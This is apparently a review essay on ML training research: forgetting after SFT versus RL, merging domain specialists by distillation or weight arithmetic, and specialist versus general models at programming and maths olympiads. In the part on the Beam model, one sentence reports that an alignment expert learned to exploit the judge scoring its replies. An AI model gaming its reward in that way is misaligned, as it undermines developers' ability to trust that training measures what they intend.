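In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models, most of them released by other organisations, before and after further training. They counted forgetting question by question because an average score can hide it. If a model forgets the answers to 80 of 1,000 questions and learns the answers to 80 others, its score stays the same.

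Some of these changes are due to lucky guesses, so they subtract the forgetting expected by chance:

F_true = F − (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1),

where F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and a is the share answered correctly. If the model in the example scored 70% both times on a test with four options, F is 8%, chance accounts for 3%, and 5% remains. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Harmon and colleagues also drew the answers with some randomness, so a model that half knows an answer can still appear to forget it.

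Forgetting was low to moderate in most cases. Models with extra pretraining on code or mathematics forgot a little in most areas, and larger ones forgot slightly less. Instruction tuning also harmed larger models less, and the clearest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason step by step greatly improved their mathematics and logic, and usually caused little forgetting except, again, in culture and general knowledge.

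The effect of size was less clear when developers gave an instruction-tuned model a lot more training in reasoning. Models trained on a broad mixture of data forgot a low to moderate amount, while some trained narrowly on code forgot a lot. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these differences. The models came from different teams with different data and methods, so this survey is better evidence of how much current models forget than of why they forget.

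Han and colleagues' largest Pythia models forgot less, but they attribute this to the small amount of new text relative to the models' size, not to size itself. In their tests on models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the larger one forgot less after training on Korean but slightly more after training on mathematics or code.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method makes a much larger difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or RL. They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on six unrelated benchmarks. Comparing a single run of each method would have been less reliable, because a model usually learns less and forgets less in a gentler run.

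The runs that no other run beat on both measures form a trade-off curve at the edge of such a plot. The RL curve was nearly flat, so models could improve at the new task with almost no forgetting. The SFT curve sloped downwards, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses on other tasks. A model that controls a robot arm followed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the trade-off persisted across model sizes.

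In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same contrast in four models. Their SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks other than the training task. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and method | Trained to follow instructions | Trained on exam questions | Trained on number puzzles |
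|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion, SFT | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, SFT | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama, 1 billion, RL | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion, RL | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, RL | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, RL | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Learning less does not explain why RL avoided forgetting. The larger Llama model gained 60.4 points on number puzzles with RL and 25.5 with SFT, although SFT improved its instruction following more.

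The larger models did not forget less than the smaller ones under SFT, and the larger Llama model forgot more, even though Chen and colleagues trained the larger models at one-twentieth the learning rate. The larger models probably had more ability to lose, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. But switching from SFT to RL removed nearly all the forgetting at both sizes.

### Distance from the original model

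Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves a model's outputs from where they started. They measure this on prompts from the new task with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The sum runs over all possible answers, and they average it over prompts.

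In the paper's simplest test, a small network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that, shown a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "9" with 0.2. RL rewards both even answers, so it could raise them in proportion to about 0.74 and 0.25, leaving 0.01 for "9". SFT on examples where the answer is always "8" would raise that answer to about 0.98 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. Both networks would then be right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence would be 0.43 for RL and 2.74 for SFT.

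The original network could also classify pictures of clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of the clothing task the network forgot as it learned the digit task, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the digit labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that SFT causes forgetting through the answers the model learns to copy, not through supervised learning itself.

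RL tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on-policy, meaning on answers that the current model writes. It can only reward answers that the model already gives some of the time, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would almost never give. RL also learns from the model's wrong answers, but this didn't affect forgetting much. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained only on the model's correct answers, updating the model as they went, it forgot about as little as with ordinary RL.

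Chen and colleagues also attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most of their RL runs. SFT on answers the original model generated before training still caused severe forgetting. But when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. Developers can therefore get much of RL's benefit without generating new answers at every step.

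The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their models, methods and tasks. When they trained the small Llama model on exam questions, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a KL divergence of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while SFT on another model's answers gave a higher KL divergence of 48.4 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points. KL divergence separated RL from SFT well but was much less useful for comparing two kinds of SFT.

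### Looking at the circuits

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on science questions. They identified its circuit, the set of attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention layer) that together produce its answers. The model trained with RL still used about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs were further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. They conclude that this distance doesn't fully predict forgetting.

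This result is a weaker objection to Shenfeld and colleagues than it first seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on old tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* is about KL divergence on the new task. Their RL model also started from the SFT model, so it had gone through both SFT and RL.

The circuit comparison is also limited because the circuits were identified with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap doesn't directly show that the circuits for old skills survived. Each circuit also includes about half of the model's heads, so some overlap is expected by chance. If the heads were chosen at random, the SFT circuit would still include 46% of the original circuit's heads, and the RL circuit would include 51%. The actual overlap is 6 points higher than chance for SFT and 17 points higher for RL. RL does seem to preserve more of the original circuit,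 while the SFT circuit overlaps with it only slightly more than a random one would.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after SFT and RL, which seems to contradict the direct comparisons by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues surveyed finished models whose developers had used different data, starting points and amounts of training. The direct comparisons controlled these factors much better, so they are stronger evidence about the effect of the training method. The survey still suggests that a well-designed SFT mixture can avoid the severe losses in Chen and colleagues' table.

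RL doesn't always protect old skills. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the original model did. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, RL in any one of the four text environments made the model worse in the other three. On-policy training limits how far a model moves at each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change.

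### Are the skills erased or only unused?

A network can fail a test of a skill that it may still partly retain. McCloskey and Cohen's network failed a sum if any of its output units was too far from the correct value. French describes a more sensitive measure called savings, which compares the time a network needs to relearn something with the time it first took to learn it. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, so they must have kept much of the old knowledge, but later tests found cases where networks had not kept it.

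French gives an example of each outcome in rats. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They adjusted to the second switch no faster than to the first, so they had apparently forgotten the original interval completely. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly, even after training on only one.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that language models often keep the skills they seem to lose. On this account, a model infers the task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks it was recently trained on. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data can then bring back the old behaviour. One method was to translate the prompt into another language, because most fine-tuning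 examples are in English.

Harmon and colleagues found many failures of this kind when they read individual answers. A model specialised in code, when asked who was president of the United States, might reply and then continue with a program, which made it hard to tell which part was the answer. Other models gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. These models had become worse at following instructions, but they may have lost no knowledge. In a more extreme example, the success rate of Chen and colleagues' larger Llama model in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on number puzzles. Two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything the model had learned about conversation, and it may have started to treat every request as a puzzle.

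Retraining is another way to test whether a model still has a skill it seems to have forgotten. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which a little retraining revived lost behaviour. But the retraining data could also be teaching the skill from scratch, so a recovered score is convincing only if the model relearns much faster than a comparable model that never had the skill.

Some changes are harder to reverse. When Han and colleagues repaired the altered output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of the forgetting, although preventing the same changes during training had removed much of it. The rest of the network had presumably already adjusted to the new embeddings. Repairing the embeddings afterward is therefore not enough, but the English skills may still have been present, because the researchers repaired only one part of the network.

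A developer may not be able to turn a general model into a narrow one just by fine-tuning it on a single subject for long enough. The evidence suggests that the model would often do badly on ordinary tests of other subjects but keep much of the underlying ability. A user might recover some of it with an unusual prompt, and anyone who can download the weights could try retraining the model. To show that a skill is gone, a developer would have to show that the model needs about as much training to regain it as a similar model would need to learn it for the first time.

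## Why are language models trained as separate specialists and then merged?

In 2026, a new way to finish training language models spread among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They copy one base model several times, train each copy by RL in a single domain, and then train one model to imitate all the copies. Researchers often justify training the copies separately by citing interference between domains in joint training. The evidence for this is mixed, since joint RL achieved less than half of the specialists' gains in two recent comparisons and nearly all of them in a third. Separate training is also easier to organise, which probably contributes at least as much to its popularity as concern about interference does.

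### From one model to several and back

Developers start from a model that has finished pretraining and usually some SFT. They make one copy for each domain, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions, and train it by RL on problems from that domain. Each copy can have its own reward. For example, a program can check a mathematical answer, while a second model has to judge whether a chat reply is helpful. The copies then serve as teachers for a student model, which usually starts from the same model they did.

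The merging step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. For each answer the student writes, the teacher for that domain computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student gets feedback on each token, whereas RL often gives one score for an answer thousands of tokens long. The student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line show how to continue from there, which a flawless proof written by the teacher would not show.

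The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Because the student's own probabilities weight the sum, a token that the student often picks and the teacher considers unlikely adds a lot to the loss. A token that the teacher likes and the student almost never picks adds very little. The forward KL divergence swaps p and q, so it heavily penalises a student that neglects anything the teacher might write. SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the forward version.

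Suppose a teacher starts a solution with algebra 60% of the time, a diagram 39% and nonsense 1%. The table compares two imperfect students.

| Student | Algebra | Diagram | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one opening | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Spreads its bets | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL gives a lower loss to the student that has settled on the teacher's most likely opening, even though it neglects another good one, while forward KL gives a lower loss to the student that covers both good openings but writes nonsense 30% of the time. An exact copy of the teacher would have zero loss under either measure, so the choice matters only while the student doesn't match the teacher exactly.

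A merged model often needs only one reliable method per problem, but a student trained by on-policy distillation learns only from its own attempts, so it has trouble picking up a method it never tries. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate three specialists, in household chores, online shopping and database queries. The student recovered 96.8% of the specialists' gains over the base model when they were its own size, but 73.3% when they had 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger specialists' answers recovered 99.3%, but it lowered scores in other domains by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A student can probably avoid this tradeoff if its teachers started from the same model as it did and still behave much as it does.

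### How developers use it

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and Kimi K3 from nine, which differ in domain and reasoning effort. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5 as another model trained with the method. They also name Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers merged specialists by SFT on the specialists' answers.

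Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used five teachers for its programming model KAT-Coder-V2.5. They covered software engineering, general agentic work, terminal commands, web programming and general knowledge. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that three alternatives to on-policy distillation often cause a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. The alternatives are averaging the teachers' weights, adding up their weight changes, and SFT on one domain after another. But the report includes no experiment comparing these methods with on-policy distillation, so the size of the effect in Kuaishou's own models is unknown.

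During on-policy distillation on long tasks, the student's text can drift so far from anything the teacher would write that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable. Kuaishou therefore first trained the student with SFT on answers written by the teachers. During distillation, a program compared the most likely next tokens of the student and teacher, and ignored the rest of an answer once the two lists had overlapped too little for several tokens in a row.

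According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage first used RL to train one model on many domains together, mainly in science and mathematics, and then trained twelve specialists. Three covered mathematics, science and code, and five covered agentic work such as search and office tasks. The other four covered following instructions, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer.

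Upstage used reverse KL as the only objective. Adding a reward for correct answers might have let the student surpass its teachers, but it would have required comparing several attempts at each prompt, and Upstage preferred to use that computation on more prompts. The company also had to reduce the data passing between models, because the teacher assigns a probability to each of the 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. The teacher instead sends 4,096 internal numbers per position, and the student's machines rebuild the probabilities from them.

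Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection, had only two teachers, an agentic expert trained on agentic tasks and reasoning and an alignment expert trained on conversation, instructions and safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the agentic expert supervised all the mathematics and code, and the alignment expert supervised all the ordinary conversation and safety prompts. For instruction following and long documents, each expert supervised a random half of the student's answers.

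The merged model did better than its best available teacher on 11 of 15 benchmarks. Its largest loss was on a test of software engineering, where the score fell from 43.4 to 40.2, and its largest gain was on a test set in a simulated bank, where the score rose from 26.0 to 35.1. Reflection had also tried SFT alone, using answers from both experts, but it did not fully recover their performance. These results suggest that merging sacrificed little performance, but they don't show whether joint RL would have done worse.

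### What joint training costs

Three projects compared joint RL with specialists. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters in four visual capabilities: perceiving fine detail, reading text and charts, solving symbolic problems, and comparing several images. Xie and colleagues tested four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of domains. The specialists' column below gives the score in each domain of the specialist trained in it.

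| Study | Before RL | Joint RL | Specialists | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, average score | 25.67 | 28.96 | 32.35 | 28.05 |
| Xiong and colleagues, average score | 67.30 | 69.31 | 73.21 | 72.39 |
| Xie and colleagues, average share of specialists' gains | 0% | 98.6% | 100% | 97.4% |

Joint RL captured 49% of the specialists' gains in the first project, 34% in the second and nearly all of them in the third. Model size can't explain the whole difference, because a 3-billion-parameter model in Xie and colleagues' experiments recovered 93% of the gains when trained on a mixture of mathematics, instructions and database queries, close to the mixture Gao and colleagues used. The difference probably comes from something in the training recipe.

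Joint training hurt performance most on tasks with several images. The average score on these tasks was 51.0 before RL. Training a specialist raised it to 53.4, but joint RL lowered it to 48.5, even though the joint training included such tasks.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. They computed a gradient for each capability at several points in the joint run and found negative cosine similarities between many pairs. They present the values only as a chart, and the signs alone are weak evidence because gradients of unrelated tasks are nearly perpendicular, so small random errors would make about half of the similarities negative. Reward was also lower in joint training than in separate training for most of the run, but the gap narrowed towards the end, so some of the difference may have been due to slower learning.

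Their specialists' scores also make it less likely that the capabilities place contradictory demands on the model. Every specialist averaged higher than the starting model across the eight benchmarks, six of which were outside its own capability. Training on reading text and charts, for example, raised the score on a counting test from 67.36 to 73.06. Three of the four specialists also averaged higher than the jointly trained model. Training on one capability at a time mostly helped the others, so the problem may lie in how the joint run combined them.

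Where joint RL works, it is also simpler, because it needs no merging stage. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it lowered scores outside the training domains by 1.1 points on average, compared with 2.5 for on-policy distillation. With the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took 383 and 416 GPU-hours for the two sets of domains, on top of training the specialists. SFT on the specialists' answers recovered almost the same share of the gains in 26 and 18 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate those answers.

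### Merging can be unbalanced too

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, plain on-policy distillation did even worse than joint RL, although each prompt went to the right teacher. They first checked whether the teachers' predictions conflicted. For each token the student wrote, they compared the highest and lowest probabilities assigned by the three teachers. The highest was typically only about 1.13 times the lowest, and it was more than 2.7 times the lowest for 0.62% of tokens. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement made the student slightly worse.

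The main problem was answer length. The loss was an average over tokens, so a domain's influence was

share of training = (number of prompts × average answer length) / (total tokens in all domains).

Answers in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while answers to instruction prompts averaged 409. Instruction prompts therefore made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, and the student's instruction following suffered most. Raising their share to a third of the tokens by adding prompts would have required about 34 times as many instruction prompts, leaving little room for the other domains.

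Gao and colleagues instead multiplied the loss on each instruction token by about 33 to give each domain equal weight. They then shifted weight towards domains where the student's probabilities still differed most from the teacher's. Shifting weight the other way, which would have evened out the size of the updates, made training collapse after 74 steps. Finally, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because several updates used the same batch of answers. The average score rose to 31.24, which recovered 83% of the specialists' gains. The rise overstates the effect of the three changes, because the improved version also used a different batch setting, under which plain distillation scored 29.28.

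In a later test with the same specialists, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*) found almost no benefit from Open-MOPD, which scored 31.39 against 31.36 for plain distillation. They also question the rule for shifting weight, because a student can write differently from its teacher without being worse. In their training run, the student's estimated score in mathematics had already matched or passed the teacher's at 170 of 200 steps, while the two models' probabilities still differed.

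Closer testing has also shrunk the advantage of on-policy distillation over SFT. Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons, including the one in *Open-MOPD*, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and training the SFT models only on teachers' correct answers. The advantages fell from between 5.5 and 34.3 points to between 0.1 and 2.8. As with the gradient methods that Kurin and colleagues tested, much of the reported gain came from a weak baseline.

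Unequal answer lengths may also explain part of why joint RL gains less than training separate specialists. If a joint run averages its loss over tokens, a domain with short answers will have little influence on that run as well. But length can't be the whole explanation, because programming answers are long and Gao and colleagues' joint model still recovered only 29% of the specialist's gain in programming.

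### Sequential RL and the case for coexistence

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four domains, either mixed together or one after another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
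| SFT, one domain after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| RL, one domain after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Sequential SFT ended 23.1% below the base model on average, while sequential RL gained 24.9%. These figures are averages of relative changes, so a large drop from a low starting score has a strong effect. With sequential SFT, the logic score fell by 71%, and without logic the average loss would have been about 7%. The gain from sequential RL was more evenly spread, and accuracy rose in all four domains.

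The explanation starts from how this kind of RL scores answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt with reward r gets an advantage of

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

In RL, the advantages for a problem always add up to zero. If two of four attempts are correct, they get +1 each and the other two get −1 each. If all four share a feature, such as a formal writing style, two push the model towards that style and two push it away, so the effects cancel and only the differences between good and bad attempts matter. SFT has no negative examples, so the model also learns the style of whatever it copies. Zhu and colleagues argue that removing the shared part reduces conflict between domains. RL also tends to stay close to the original model, which keeps the changes small.

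Their measurements fit this account. The total change to the weights had a length of about 0.03 after RL and 7.4 after SFT. The cosine similarity between the changes for different domains was about 0.00001 with RL and at least 0.1 with SFT. Two random directions in a space with 1.5 billion dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so the RL changes look unrelated to one another. Training on one domain could still affect another, since RL on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5.

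Sequential training, which gives each domain its own RL stage, gained about twice as much as mixed RL did (24.9% compared with 12.6%). This result supports training on one domain at a time, even though it contradicts the idea that RL in one domain ruins performance in the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mixed RL did worse partly because some domains produce much larger gradients than others.

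If the changes barely interact, developers don't have to train the domains in sequence either. They can train them in parallel and combine the results, as Zhu and colleagues propose with Parallel-RL. With twelve domains, this could save a lot of time. But the evidence comes from one small model, trained by changing only small add-on matrices. Longer runs may interfere more, and RL did harm other skills in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*.

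### Adding up the weight changes

Small, unrelated changes should also be easy to merge without further training. A method called task arithmetic starts with the base model's weights, θ₀, and adds each specialist's changes to them:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ c_d · (θ_d − θ₀),

where θ_d are the weights of the specialist in domain d and c_d is a chosen multiplier. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the mathematics specialist and 0.45 in the programming specialist, multipliers of 1 give a merged value of 0.55. Plain averaging of three specialists is the same calculation with multipliers of 1/3, so it shrinks every specialist's changes. In Gao and colleagues' tests, averaging scored 27.87 and task arithmetic 30.46, which was better than both joint RL and plain distillation.

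Yang and colleagues also found that task arithmetic worked well. It scored 31.48, about the same as on-policy distillation and slightly above the separate specialists (31.10). Starting distillation from the merged weights raised the score to 32.22, though programming got about a point worse. For Xiong and colleagues' vision-language model, merging weights scored 70.89, which was better than joint RL (69.31) but worse than distillation (72.39).

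In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the best merging method took minutes on an ordinary processor, plus some testing to choose the settings. It recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains in the 8-billion-parameter model and 87.3% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. It also worked better for mathematics, instructions and database queries (96.6% on average) than for three kinds of agentic work (87.9%). Specialists in similar domains may require different changes to the same parts of the network. The see-saw effect that Kuaishou describes is therefore plausible for small models or overlapping domains, but merging weights doesn't inevitably cause it.

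### Interference or convenience?

A developer might train specialists separately even if the domains never interfered. Xie and colleagues point out that each specialist can have its own algorithm, rewards and equipment, and that different teams can work at the same time. In a joint run, changing the training recipe for one domain may require retuning the others.

When Reflection trained Beam, its first recipe for the alignment expert improved conversation for a while and then collapsed, because the model learned to exploit the judge that scored its replies. The second recipe stopped improving early, and only a later version worked. Because the alignment expert was trained separately, Reflection could revise it without repeating the agentic expert's much larger RL campaign. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists independent training and testing as an advantage of the approach.

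How developers divide the domains also suggests interference isn't their only concern. Reflection trained its agentic expert on seven kinds of work together, including software engineering, mathematics and web search. Upstage trained one model on many domains before making any specialists. If these companies thought joint RL was generally harmful, they would probably have separated more of this work. Reflection mainly separates tasks with a checkable result from conversations that need a judge, and the training methods also differ most between these two groups.

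Interference still occurs within these experts. Reflection trained the alignment expert on tasks where a simulated user withheld information, so that the expert would learn to ask for what it needed. The expert then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection solved this by adding penalties to the reward, and kept both kinds of task in the same expert.

The two explanations overlap. If every change in one domain disturbs the others, a joint run is slow and hard to tune, even if a well-tuned one could match the specialists. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a joint run can be tuned that well for three domains in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same comparison for a dozen domains in a model with several hundred billion parameters, where interference could be weaker because of the extra capacity or stronger because of the extra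 domains.

### The product is still a generalist

Developers merge the specialists because they want to offer one model. Gao and colleagues note that running several specialised models is often too expensive, and many requests need more than one skill. Reflection hid hard reasoning problems in casual conversations to test whether a merged model reasoned well only when a prompt looked like the agentic expert's training data. It found no significant drop in performance. However, the model sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, so some of the agentic expert's habits depended on how the prompt looked.

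Each specialist is a copy of a general model with a comparatively short period of extra training in one domain, so it still has broad abilities. Xiong and colleagues' specialists even got better at most tasks outside their own domains. Separate training is therefore not evidence that a model performs better when it lacks other skills, but it does show that the best training for a skill can be training on that skill alone, at least in the last stage.

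A developer also has less to gain from selling the specialists separately when a merged student performs nearly as well. In the better-tuned experiments, one merged student kept most of the gains of three or four specialists and sometimes slightly outperformed them. A customer who needs only one skill would usually get little or no improvement from the specialist, which would cost about as much to run because it is the same size.

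## Do specialists still beat generalists when both are large?

Specialists still lead in some domains, including hurricane forecasting, chess and protein structure prediction. In contest programming and olympiad mathematics, general language models have caught up with the systems that companies built specially for those contests, and have mostly passed them. These comparisons rarely match the two sides for size, training or computation, so they are better evidence of which side is ahead than of why. The best evidence on when broad training stops helping comes from experiments that train models of the same size with and without it.

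### Contest programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specialist it made by training its general reasoning model o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its engineers also designed a search procedure by hand. Following this procedure, the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on random test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose 50 programs to submit.

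OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system with early versions of o3, the general model that followed o1. The table also gives ratings on CodeForces, a programming contest site.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi with its full search procedure | 2214 | 213 |
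| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

o3 won without the hand-made procedure. It had learned during RL to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one. It also needed only 1,024 attempts per problem. The weakness of o1-ioi was in choosing what to submit. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, so it had already written programs good enough for gold but couldn't pick them out.

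Comparing o1-ioi with o3 means comparing a specialist from one generation with a generalist from the next. o3 had more RL than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the IOI problems also had newer training data. Within the o1 generation, specialising helped a lot. Extra training raised the rating by 134 points, and the search procedure added another 407. It would have been fairer to compare o3 with a specialist made from o3, but the paper doesn't include one.

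*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) compares specialists with the general models they came from. The general models were two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which use 3 billion and 55 billion parameters per token. The table gives single-attempt results, as a percentage of points at the IOI and of problems solved in the other two tests.

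| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university teams) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Nemotron, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Small Nemotron, programming specialist | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large Nemotron, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Large Nemotron, programming specialist | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

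Specialising more than doubled the small model's scores but raised the large model's by only 2 to 5 points. Ficek and colleagues attribute the difference to the large model's much stronger starting point. The models were also trained differently. The small one trained on 1.2 million examples three times and then had RL, while the large one trained on 478,000 examples once, without RL. More training might have widened the large specialist's lead over its base model.

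The specialists' best advantage here is cost. The small specialist came close to the large general model, and beat it at the IOI, while using about one-eighteenth as many parameters per token, so someone who only wants contest programs could save a lot of money. But general models have the highest scores in the table, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the specialists' training examples.

Search made a bigger difference than specialising. The large model's general version earned about 273 points at IOI 2025 in a single attempt, and its specialist earned 304. When the specialist could submit 50 programs per problem and revise them using their scores, it reached 502. Some of that gain may come from the specialised training, which included examples of revising a solution. But a general model can benefit from search too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight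 Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold level at IOI 2025 by generating many programs and choosing among them. A single attempt by the same model earned 40.7% of the points in their tests, and gold required 73%.

Ficek and colleagues tuned a version of the large specialist for IOI 2026 and ran it live, under the contestants' time limits and without internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a perfect 600 for each of two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in a workflow where they solve, review and verify over several sessions. The two projects used different models and procedures, so the 65-point gap doesn't measure the value of broad training.

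These results also don't show how much interference affects a generalist's programming. To measure that, researchers would have to train two models of the same size on the same programming data and add the rest of the generalist's data to only one of them. The small specialist's large gain doesn't isolate the effect of interference, because its general version had much less training on contest problems. The comparison of Gato with an Atari-only network of the same size comes closer, but it didn't match the amount of Atari training.

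### Olympiad mathematics

The strongest AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were specialists in 2024 and general models in 2025. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2024 systems depended on formal verification. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic geometry engine. Reliable checking let these systems generate large amounts of training data and search through many possible proofs. They finished one point below gold. They took two to three days to solve four of the six problems, according to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster.

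A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI each solved five problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under the contest's time limits. Former medallists graded those proofs, while the IMO certified Google's result.

The general models had the practical advantage of being able to read the problems as written and explain a proof without translating it into Lean. They were also a year newer, and RL on reasoning had improved quickly during that year. The results therefore don't show how much of their success came from breadth rather than better training, or whether a new formal system with the same resources would have lost.

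By July 2026 several models could solve every problem on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) exam. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 scored the full 42 points. It is the lightest language model in a Chinese social media company's family. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in two agent systems. Models audited these proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

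| Year | System | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | specialists | 4 of 6 problems, one point short of gold |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | general | 35 of 42, gold level |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | general | 35 of 42, gold |
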